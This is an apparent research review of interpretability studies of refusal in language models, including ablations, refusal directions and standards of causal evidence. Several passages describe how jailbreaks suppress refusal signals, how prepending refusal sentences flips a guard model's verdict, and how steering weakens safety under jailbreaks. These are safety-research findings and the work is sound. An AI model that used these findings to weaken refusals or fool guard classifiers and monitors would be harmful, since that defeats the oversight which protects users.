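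The attention-steering row suggests another explanation. That method doesn't touch the feature directly, but at a similar refusal rate it lowered scores on both tests by about as much. The losses may come from any strong push towards refusal, or from any strong disturbance, rather than from a second function of this feature. Holding unrelated features at equally high levels would help distinguish these possibilities. O'Brien and colleagues say that a feature can mediate refusal without being devoted to it.

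### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer the organisation of the brain from injuries. If an injury impairs one ability and spares another, the two may depend on different parts of the brain, or the first may be harder, so that any damage affects it sooner. A second patient with the opposite pattern completes a double dissociation, which rules out an explanation based on difficulty alone.

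The classic case comes from memory research. After surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form lasting new memories but could still repeat a short list of digits. In 1969, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient, K.F., who could repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning.

Neuropsychologists have also identified limits to this reasoning. In 1995, David Plaut damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read. Damage in one place mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, and severe damage in another mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. No part of the network was dedicated to either kind, so opposite patterns don't require separate modules. Researchers also tend to seek out and report unusual patients, and when many patients are measured imperfectly, some will show opposite patterns by chance. The brain may also reorganise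 after an injury, in which case the patient's abilities don't show what the damaged part used to do.

For refusal, a double dissociation would mean that removing component A impairs refusal but not harm recognition, while removing component B does the reverse. Unlike in patient studies, researchers can apply both ablations to identical copies of a model, so individual differences don't confound the comparison. But they can also search thousands of possible ablations for a striking pattern, which makes the selection problem worse.

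If the model refuses because it recognises harm, removing harm recognition will also end those refusals, so the second half of the pattern can't appear. Adding a type of refusal that doesn't depend on harm would solve this. The table shows the expected results if A turns any reason for declining into a refusal and B recognises harm.

| Removed | Recognises harm | Refuses harmful requests | Declines impossible tasks |
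|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |

The double dissociation is between the first and last columns. Testing only harmful requests would show that A can fail without affecting recognition, but not the reverse.

### Harm recognition and refusal

Zhao and colleagues compared a model's usual behaviour, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with cases where it answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, these exceptions grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the whole prompt they grouped by whether the model refused it. In Llama-2, the directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

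*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found a possible confound in reading harm at the last token of the instruction. In its data, 84% of harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. The choice of last token explained the harm direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs, so the paper stopped using that direction for comparison. If the prompts used by Zhao and colleagues differ similarly in their endings, some of their grouping by harm may be grouping by punctuation.

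The low cosine adds little, because even unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. The same caution applies to *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which reports a cosine of at most 0.10 in a multilingual model between the harm direction and the change in activity that accompanies refusal. Its evidence on depth is more useful. The separation between harmful and harmless requests peaked at layer 9, while the change accompanying refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. The model thus seems to recognize harm before it writes a refusal, as expected if the first step is an input to the second.

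Interventions provide better evidence that the refusal and harmfulness directions differ. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction on harmless requests left the model's "No" answers about harm in place, perhaps only because the direction makes negative words more likely. Their conference slides also describe the test on a harmful request, where the model normally answers "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No", as did subtracting the harmfulness direction. Adding a direction that represented harm would have kept the answer at "Certainly", so the refusal direction does something different. However, the result also supports the suspicion that it makes negative words more likely.

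Wu and colleagues claim a full "causal double dissociation" between recognising harm and refusing, but their results contradict this because strengthening recognition led to refusal in two of the three models. They say strengthening recognition changes how a model understands a request without triggering refusal. That was true of Llama, which refused only 9.5% of the ambiguous prompts it had come to read as malicious, but Mistral and Qwen refused about 93% of theirs.

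Training may also change how closely the harmfulness and refusal directions are linked. *HARC* (2026) presents a training method designed to couple them. Its abstract reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusal, suppress both directions before the answer begins. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that some jailbreaks mainly suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal strong. A separation found with one set of prompts or one model may therefore not hold for another.

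### Different kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared directions from eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.06, between mistaken refusals of safe requests and refusals of incomplete requests, to 0.92, between refusals of hate speech and refusals to help with crime.

Some of this variation comes from the source of the prompts rather than the kind of refusal. The safety-refusal directions from two datasets, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, had a cosine similarity of 0.66. CoCoNot's safety direction had a higher cosine similarity, 0.72, with CoCoNot's direction for questions with no determinate answer.

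Joad and colleagues then added each direction on 200 test prompts, split equally among harmful requests that the model normally refused, harmful requests it normally answered, harmless requests it normally refused, and harmless requests it normally answered. Every direction raised refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, so the researchers described them as a single control knob. At the highest strengths, however, differences between the directions would be hard to see. One direction made Gemma refuse every harmful prompt and 97% of the harmless ones, so another could hardly raise refusal further.

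*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* controls the prompts much more tightly. It uses 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unknowable, one makes an unsafe request, and the other two are minimally edited versions of these that the model should answer. The study covers three chat models and a further-trained version of each, and keeps only sets on which all six models behaved as intended.

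In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, the directions for ignorance and safety refusals had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. The paper also reports that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction. This adds no evidence beyond the cosine, because the common direction is defined as the midline between the two, and two directions with cosine c always have √((1 + c)/2) of their length along their midline.

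Probes trained on safety refusals identified ignorance refusals with 81% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on ignorance refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the edited prompts, strongly in Llama but only slightly in Gemma. The paper concludes that models first commit to refusing and then specify the reason. It did not measure how removing the shared direction affects both kinds of refusal, so it does not show that either kind depends on that direction.

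Khindkar and Povarova did run removal tests in both directions, ablating their harm features and their self-reference features in turn.

| Ablated features | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tied to harm | 55% | 100% |
| Tied to the model itself | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed neither rate. Of the studies that separate kinds of refusal, this one comes closest to a double dissociation, though with only about 20 prompts per cell. The evidence is stronger for the harm features. Ablating them raised a judge's compliance score for harmful requests by 0.85 on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50) and barely changed the score for questions about the model. Ablating the other features mostly replaced formal refusals with deflections.

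The pattern also depends on the layer. Near the end of the model, ablating harm features raised compliance by 0.75 on harmful requests and by 0.65 on questions about the model, so it was hardly selective. Many of the features were not specific to harm. Automatic descriptions of the 15 highest-ranked harm features linked three directly to harm and four to related subjects such as biology procedures and programming. Ablating the whole set may have reduced refusal partly by changing how the model processed the subject of the request.

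### Searching for a selective effect

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a double dissociation between refusing and producing harmful text. They scored individual weights by how much each contributed to harmful answers, excluded those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful output fell sharply in one Llama and two Qwen models, even when the researchers forced answers to begin compliantly. Removing weights important for refusal instead impaired refusal and left the ability to produce harmful text intact.

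Orgad and colleagues used good controls. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size did almost nothing, and removing the next-ranked weights generally had a smaller effect. When they targeted factual knowledge instead, harmful output fell roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the method doesn't isolate every ability it targets.

The two functions are still not independent. Removing the harmful-text weights also made the models refuse more, perhaps because some of those weights normally suppress refusal. In an OLMo-3 model from an early stage of chat training, the removal cut harmful output by 82%, but by only 39% when the model could no longer refuse, so much of the apparent loss of ability was extra refusal. After a later stage of training, the reduction was 98% with refusal available and 94% without it, which is much better evidence that the two functions are separate.

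Other abilities also declined, with instruction following showing the largest loss on the general tests. The altered models refused more harmless questions about finance and began refusing requests to identify or explain harm. Orgad and colleagues found that the abilities to identify and explain harm were mostly intact once they forced the models past the refusal. This is evidence that knowledge of harm survives, but a model that has to be forced past a refusal is no longer behaving normally.

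They also report that the weights for producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harm are largely different sets. This alone is weak evidence that the functions are separate, because in tests by Eswar and colleagues, two methods selected mostly different neuron rows that had the same effect on refusal.

The search favoured a selective result because it excluded weights needed for ordinary tasks and the researchers chose its settings to reduce harm with little loss of performance. The result therefore shows that a selective ablation exists, but not that the model naturally separates harmful behaviour from ordinary tasks.

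The same reservation applies to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which studies guard models. These models label other models' responses as harmful or not, and in some cases also as refusals. In one common training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labeled "unharmful", and guard models seem to have learned this association as a shortcut. The researchers tested this by putting three different refusal sentences, one at a time, in front of harmful responses. At least one of the three changed WildGuard-7B's verdict to unharmful for 38% of the responses, compared with 0.7% for three unrelated sentences.

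Feng and colleagues trained a mask to switch off the heads and neurons responsible for the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. In the five guards that also label refusals, the F1 score for that task changed by at most about two points. This is a one-way dissociation, because they didn't look for components whose removal would impair refusal recognition but leave the shortcut intact. The training objective also favored preserving correct labels, so the mask was optimized to produce this pattern.

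WildGuard-7B's overall accuracy stayed stable after masking, but its errors changed. It correctly labelled 93% of genuine refusals, down from 98%, and 93% of compliant responses, up from 89%. Because it labelled fewer responses of both kinds as refusals, some of its resistance to the added sentences may come from this general shift rather than from losing the shortcut.

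## What stronger validation would require

When researchers find a selective ablation by searching for one, the result is partly due to the search. Three papers from 2026 propose general rules for matching claims to evidence, and many of the tests needed for stronger validation come from older research on other behaviours.

### Stating the assumptions

*Position*, by Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (May 2026), audits ten interpretability papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an observed effect supports one causal explanation over another. For example, if ablating some neurons ends refusal, concluding that the model normally uses those neurons to refuse requires two assumptions: that the ablation did not activate a pathway the model does not normally use, and that the score measures refusal rather than its wording. A larger drop in refusals does not make either assumption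 more likely to be true.

None of the ten papers had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four stated none. Five treated a validation score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support without this extra argument, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, which were about how the methods fail, did not.

The audit is weak evidence about the field because Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and only one person coded them. A follow-up with two coders covered 30 papers and again found no such section, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one. Some of the coding also seems harsh. The audit lists no test that could have refuted the account of GPT-2-small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), although that paper sets three tests for its account and reports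 that the account fails the hardest ones.

Lin and Liu ask researchers to state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. The main text should then number the assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusion would change if one failed. For example, if the effect in a refusal study turned out to run through normally inactive neurons, the claim would narrow from "the model refuses this way" to "this change can make the model refuse". Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate.

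### Matching the wording to the method

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) uses refusal as its running example and sorts evidence into three levels: associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened on a particular prompt. A probe supports the claim that refusal can be predicted from a layer, and an intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. Neither shows that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks.

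Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 they could score, 99 (53.5%) used wording that could imply a higher level than the method reached. In 23 cases the gap was two levels, typically because a paper described a probing result as something the model "encodes". Excluding claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit" lowers the share to 47.0%.

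The exact share is uncertain because language models did the labelling, with some human checks. The main labels came from Claude Opus 4.5, and when the same model relabelled the claims with a fixed prompt, the share fell to 41.9%. Agreement among seven models about the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below Joshi and colleagues' target of 0.6. The paper also ranks the verb "encodes" inconsistently, putting it on the highest level in its codebook and the lowest in its checklist for researchers. Joshi and colleagues say the figure reflects loose vocabulary and is no reason to distrust the findings themselves.

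The checklist is still useful because researchers who follow it name the exact quantity they measured, the explanations they haven't ruled out, and the models and prompts the claim applies to.

### Saying in advance what would refute the claim

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposes pairing every positive result with a control that could defeat it, and fixing both before looking at the test data. Its experiments concern models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a false report that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The models seldom mentioned the expert when they explained their answers, and the experiments tested whether the explanations still drew on the report internally.

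In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that predicts which option the report named. Removing it shifted the next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation more than removing a random direction drawn to match the natural variation of the model's activity. Eftekharizadeh then refitted the direction after scrambling the labels, so that it could not represent the named option. Removing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The rule fixed in advance required the upper confidence limit for that share to be below 50%, so the claim failed.

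The original effect was 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the report itself. Large refusal effects may survive this control much more often, but the control takes little effort to copy. Researchers could label their harmful and harmless prompts at random, compute a "refusal direction" from those labels, and ablate it. The directions that Foo and Lee fitted between benign prompts served a similar purpose.

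Two results from Llama-3.2-1B show why the other precautions matter. One effect was 0.0018 on the prompts used to settle the design, with an interval above zero, but −0.0006 on the test prompts, with an interval that included zero. Another effect passed the rule, but the intervention changed the model's state about three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random one, although all three directions had length one. Refusal studies that use projection face the same problem, so they should report the size of the change for both the controls and the refusal direction.

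In Eftekharizadeh's scheme, a failed control supports only the verdict "not established". The component might still matter at another layer or through a pathway the test missed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced GPT-2-small's answer in the sentences about Mary and John to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups, and proposed three criteria for judging the circuit.

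A circuit is faithful if it can do the task about as well as the whole model. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested this for a circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts which name completes a sentence. It kept the circuit and replaced the activity of everything else with its average on similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar but remove the information about which name is correct. A test for refusal has to include harmless requests, because a broken model that refuses everything would look faithful on harmful ones.

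The main objection is that the faithfulness score depends on choices nobody has standardised. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes faithfulness as often defined ad hoc and splits it into two measures, how well the circuit performs and how closely it matches the model. These can disagree. For example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found heads that lower the correct name's score, and a circuit without them could outperform the model while matching it less well. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) reports that circuits found by patching often do poorly on plain task accuracy. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that many circuits may reach the same score, so a good score doesn't identify a single circuit.

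A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. Write F for the score, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for some of the circuit's components. Completeness requires that

F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K) for every choice of K

Suppose either component A or component B is enough for refusal, and the proposed circuit contains only A. The circuit is faithful, because A alone produces refusal. But if A is removed from both the circuit and the whole model, the circuit stops refusing while the model still refuses through B, which shows that the circuit is missing a component.

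Testing every subset K is impossible for large circuits, since a circuit of 90 neurons has about 10²⁷ subsets, and testing too small a sample can give an unreliable answer. Many researchers, including Chen and colleagues in their work on OR gates, therefore remove the whole circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. This test is easier to run, but incomplete circuits can pass it more easily. If refusal needs a chain of components, removing any one of them stops refusal, so a "circuit" consisting of only that component would seem complete.

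A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), researchers often test this by ablating components of the circuit and looking for a change in behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that removing components one at a time can mislead, because each removal may break the circuit even though removing several together leaves it intact. Suppose component D adds 4 to a refusal score, E subtracts 4, and F adds 3, so the total is 3. Removing D gives −1, removing E gives 7, and removing F gives 0. If the circuit must reproduce the original score, all three look essential, but F alone also gives 3.

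Comparing candidate circuits with random sets of connections can rule out chance, but it doesn't solve these problems, because it can't help anyone choose between candidates that all beat the random sets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all of its random sets.

### Testing an explanation as well as a location

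The three criteria test whether researchers have the right components. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction also test a hypothesis about what the components do.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information each component uses. Researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on another prompt for which that information is the same. If some neurons respond only to whether a request is harmful, their activity on a harmful request about explosives should be interchangeable with their activity on one about fraud. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their activity from any prompt. If the model stops refusing after these replacements, the hypothesis is incomplete.

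The main objection to causal scrubbing is that a false or empty hypothesis can pass. A hypothesis that the neurons may depend on anything in the prompt permits no replacements, so the behaviour can't change. Averages can also hide errors. If scrubbing raises a refusal score from 6 to 9 on half the prompts and lowers it from 6 to 3 on the other half, the average is still 6. Researchers should therefore compare results prompt by prompt and favour hypotheses that permit many replacements. A failure can also be misleading, because combining activity from several prompts may produce activity that is off-distribution.

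Causal abstraction starts with a simple causal model of the behaviour, such as "refuse if the request is harmful or impossible". Researchers match each variable to a part of the network, copy that part's activity between runs, and check whether the network behaves as the causal model predicts. Suppose component A might represent either harm or a general decision to decline. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts when researchers copy A's activity from one request to another. "Ordinary" means harmless and possible, and the harmful request is one the network could fulfil.

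| Copied from | Copied to | Prediction if A represents harm | Prediction if A represents declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Ordinary | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ordinary | Harmful | Answers | Answers |
| Impossible | Harmful | Answers | Refuses |
| Ordinary | Impossible | Refuses | Answers |

The usual pairs of harmful and ordinary requests can't distinguish the two explanations, because both would score 100% on the first two rows. Only the results on impossible requests show which is right.

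Researchers can match variables to the network by training a direction to make the predictions come true, as in distributed alignment search. The main objection is that a high score may then reflect what the training found rather than how the network works. Lin and Liu call such matches spurious alignments. Researchers can partly guard against them by fitting the direction on some combinations of requests and testing it on others, such as fitting on the first two rows and testing on the last two.

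### What each claim needs

The table extends the earlier ranking of claims. A result in the last column refutes the claim as worded, although a weaker version may still be true.

| Claim | Least evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The component contains information about harm | On prompts from new sources, a probe beats a classifier that sees only the text | No probe beats the text-only classifier |
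| It influences refusal | A change within its natural range alters judged refusal on held-out prompts more than the same change to matched components | Matched components have the same effect |
| It is necessary for refusing a stated kind of request | Removing it ends refusal on held-out requests of that kind, the answers stay coherent, and restoring it brings refusal back | The model still refuses without it |
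| It is sufficient for refusal | Setting it to its usual level on harmful requests makes the model refuse ordinary ones coherently | The model refuses only at unnatural strengths |
| It is specific to refusal | Harm recognition and instruction following survive its removal, ideally with a double dissociation | Those abilities decline along with refusal |
| It implements refusal | An account of what it reads and writes in ordinary runs correctly predicts new removals, copies and additions | The predictions fail, or the effect depends on a route that is inactive in ordinary runs |
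| It is the only part that does so | Joint removals and searches by other methods reveal no alternative | A largely different set works equally well |
| The finding holds for chat models in general | The same procedure, fixed in advance, succeeds in several model families | It fails in one of them |

Because of self-repair, a component can implement refusal without being necessary for it. The row for "implements" therefore requires correct predictions, which may include predicting that a particular removal will have no effect.

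If a direction or patch was trained for its effect, the same row also requires comparing that effect with the effect of copying the whole state. Clamping later neurons can detect some of the abnormal routes.

### Ninety neurons in model M

In this invented example, researchers claim that "these 90 neurons implement refusal in model M." They found the neurons using one set of harmful requests and tested them on 500 others. To remove a neuron, they set its activation to its average on harmless requests. All the figures in the table are also made up.

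| Test | Result | Consequence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all 90 on held-out requests | Refusal falls from 96% to 41% | "Implement refusal" becomes "influence refusal" |
| Remove 100 random sets of 90 from the same layers | Refusal falls by 2 points on average and 7 at most | The influence is real |
| Repeat on requests from a different source | Refusal falls from 94% to 62% | The size of the effect depends on the requests |
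| Restore 25 of the 90 and leave 65 removed | Refusal returns to 92% | "90" becomes "25" |
| Remove only those 25 | Refusal falls to 44% | The smaller set has nearly the whole effect |
| Search again with the 25 removed, then remove the 40 new neurons alone | Refusal falls to 93% | The 40 seem unimportant by themselves |
| Remove the 25 and the 40 together | Refusal falls to 13% | The 25 are not the only neurons involved |
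| Set the 25 to their levels on harmful requests while the model reads ordinary ones | Refusal rises from 1% to 11% | The 25 are not sufficient |
| Copy the 25 from matched harmless requests, then copy the whole state | The refusal score falls by 5, then by 8 | The effect does not exceed that of the whole state |
| Check formatting instructions on harmless tasks | Compliance falls from 88% to 71%, against 86% for random sets of 25 | The effect is not specific to refusal |
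| Repeat the full procedure in three other models | Refusal falls by 60, 48 and 6 points | The claim applies to M and perhaps some similar models |

The first row already casts doubt on the word "implement", because the model still refuses 41% of requests without the neurons and the row doesn't show what the neurons compute. A claim that the neurons are necessary for refusing these requests would also fail. The random sets rule out general damage from removing any 90 neurons in those layers, but a stricter control would run the same search with scrambled labels.

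Restoring some of the disabled neurons changes how many the claim should include. With 25 of the original 90 working again, disabling the other 65 causes a drop of only four points, so most of the 90 contributed little to the effect.

Removing the 25 components alone lowers refusal by 52 points, and removing the 40 alone lowers it by 3. If these effects were additive, removing both groups would lower refusal by 55 points, to 41%, but the actual drop is 83 points. The extra 28 points suggest that the 40 can partly replace the 25. To tell parallel redundancy from self-repair, the researchers would still have to remove the 25 while holding the 40 at their original activity.

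Performance on formatting instructions fell by 17 points, so some of the missing refusals may reflect damaged instruction following. Reading the answers would show how many help with the harmful request.

The evidence supports a much narrower claim: "In model M, refusal of direct harmful requests depends partly on 25 neurons, whose role other neurons can partly fill. Changing them also weakens instruction following." To justify the word "implement", the researchers would have to identify what information the 25 neurons receive and what they pass on, and then predict the result of a test they had not yet run. For example, if the neurons represent harm, copying their activity from a harmless but impossible request into a harmful one should reduce refusal.

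### Planting the answer

No test in an ordinary model can confirm that researchers have found the true mechanism, because nobody knows what it is. One solution is to build a model with a known refusal mechanism and see which methods find it. Nobody seems to have published such a study for refusal. The pathways that Liu and Chen planted come close, but they were traps for interventions, not the normal source of the behaviour. Eftekharizadeh's false expert report is a known cause of the model's answer, but its route through the network is still unknown.

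To test methods for finding refusal mechanisms, researchers could take a model that rarely refuses and install neurons that detect one type of request and trigger a refusal. They could add a second group that triggers the refusal only when the first is missing, and decoy neurons that respond to the same requests without affecting the output. A separate team would then look for the mechanism without being told where it is.

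A model with deliberately planted refusal neurons would expose errors that behavioural tests miss. Suppose it contains 20 planted neurons and a search returns 90, including 18 of the 20. The search has found 90% of the mechanism, but 80% of the neurons it returned are not part of it. Removing all 90 might still end refusal completely, in which case a behavioural test would reveal neither the 2 missed neurons nor the 72 wrong ones.

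If a method failed to find a simple refusal mechanism that people had planted in a model, that would be a good reason to doubt its results elsewhere. Success would be harder to interpret, because a planted mechanism is probably tidier than one that emerges in training, and a method that finds the planted kind could still miss the other.

### Unfamiliar requests

A claim about how a model refused 500 test requests may be interesting even if it applies only to them, but safety uses require it to hold for requests that the researchers never tried, including some from people deliberately looking for failures. A monitor might read the 25 neurons to detect requests that the model should refuse, or a developer might strengthen those neurons to repair a weakness. If a backup mechanism handles the untested requests, the monitor will be reading the wrong neurons.

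Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, show how an intervention can pass the standard tests and fail this one. They tested five steering methods on four chat models, aiming to reduce mistaken refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In the main experiment, they also tried to make each method preserve refusal of truly harmful requests, in most cases by including examples of such refusals in its training data.

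Most of the methods reduced mistaken refusals with little loss of general ability. Goyal and Daumé then tested safety on harmful requests from the same source as the training data, and on 2,500 combinations of 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard 2 did not classify as harmful, and the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points.

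| Model | Direct requests, before steering | Change | Requests with jailbreaks, before steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Steering mostly preserved safety on direct requests, with some exceptions in the Llama models, but it reduced safety under jailbreaks in all 20 combinations of model and method. One method makes its direction perpendicular to a direction for true refusal, and safety under jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points. A developer who had tested only direct requests would have thought that steering affected only mistaken refusals.

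Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make harmful requests resemble harmless ones internally, so steering towards compliance affects them too. They base this on a two-dimensional plot of activity in one layer of the Qwen model, which fits the explanation but doesn't test it. The comparison also doesn't include a random direction, so general disturbance could explain some of the loss. The loss matters to someone deciding whether to use the method, whatever its cause, but a claim about mechanism requires knowing the cause.

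For safety claims, the test set needs types of request that played no part in finding the component or tuning the intervention, such as requests in other languages, long conversations and new jailbreaks. Prompts held back from the same collection are not enough on their own.

### Control without a full explanation

Many researchers would reply that useful control doesn't require understanding the full mechanism, since a developer can use a direction that reliably reduces harmful answers without knowing what it represents. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems directly. As Joshi and colleagues describe the position, researchers should choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal,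 and judge their progress by behaviour on those tasks.

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features that stopped working when the type of data changed.

The steering results support part of each position. Goyal and Daumé found the weakness by testing behaviour, without a theory of how the models refuse, so a demanding practical test can replace some mechanistic evidence, but only for the kinds of attack that someone thought to include. Understanding the mechanism would be most valuable for predicting the kinds it leaves out, and no refusal study has yet shown that it can do this reliably.

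In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had made a similar practical shift, from trying to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems that internal activity would reveal. Anthropic already runs monitors based partly on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
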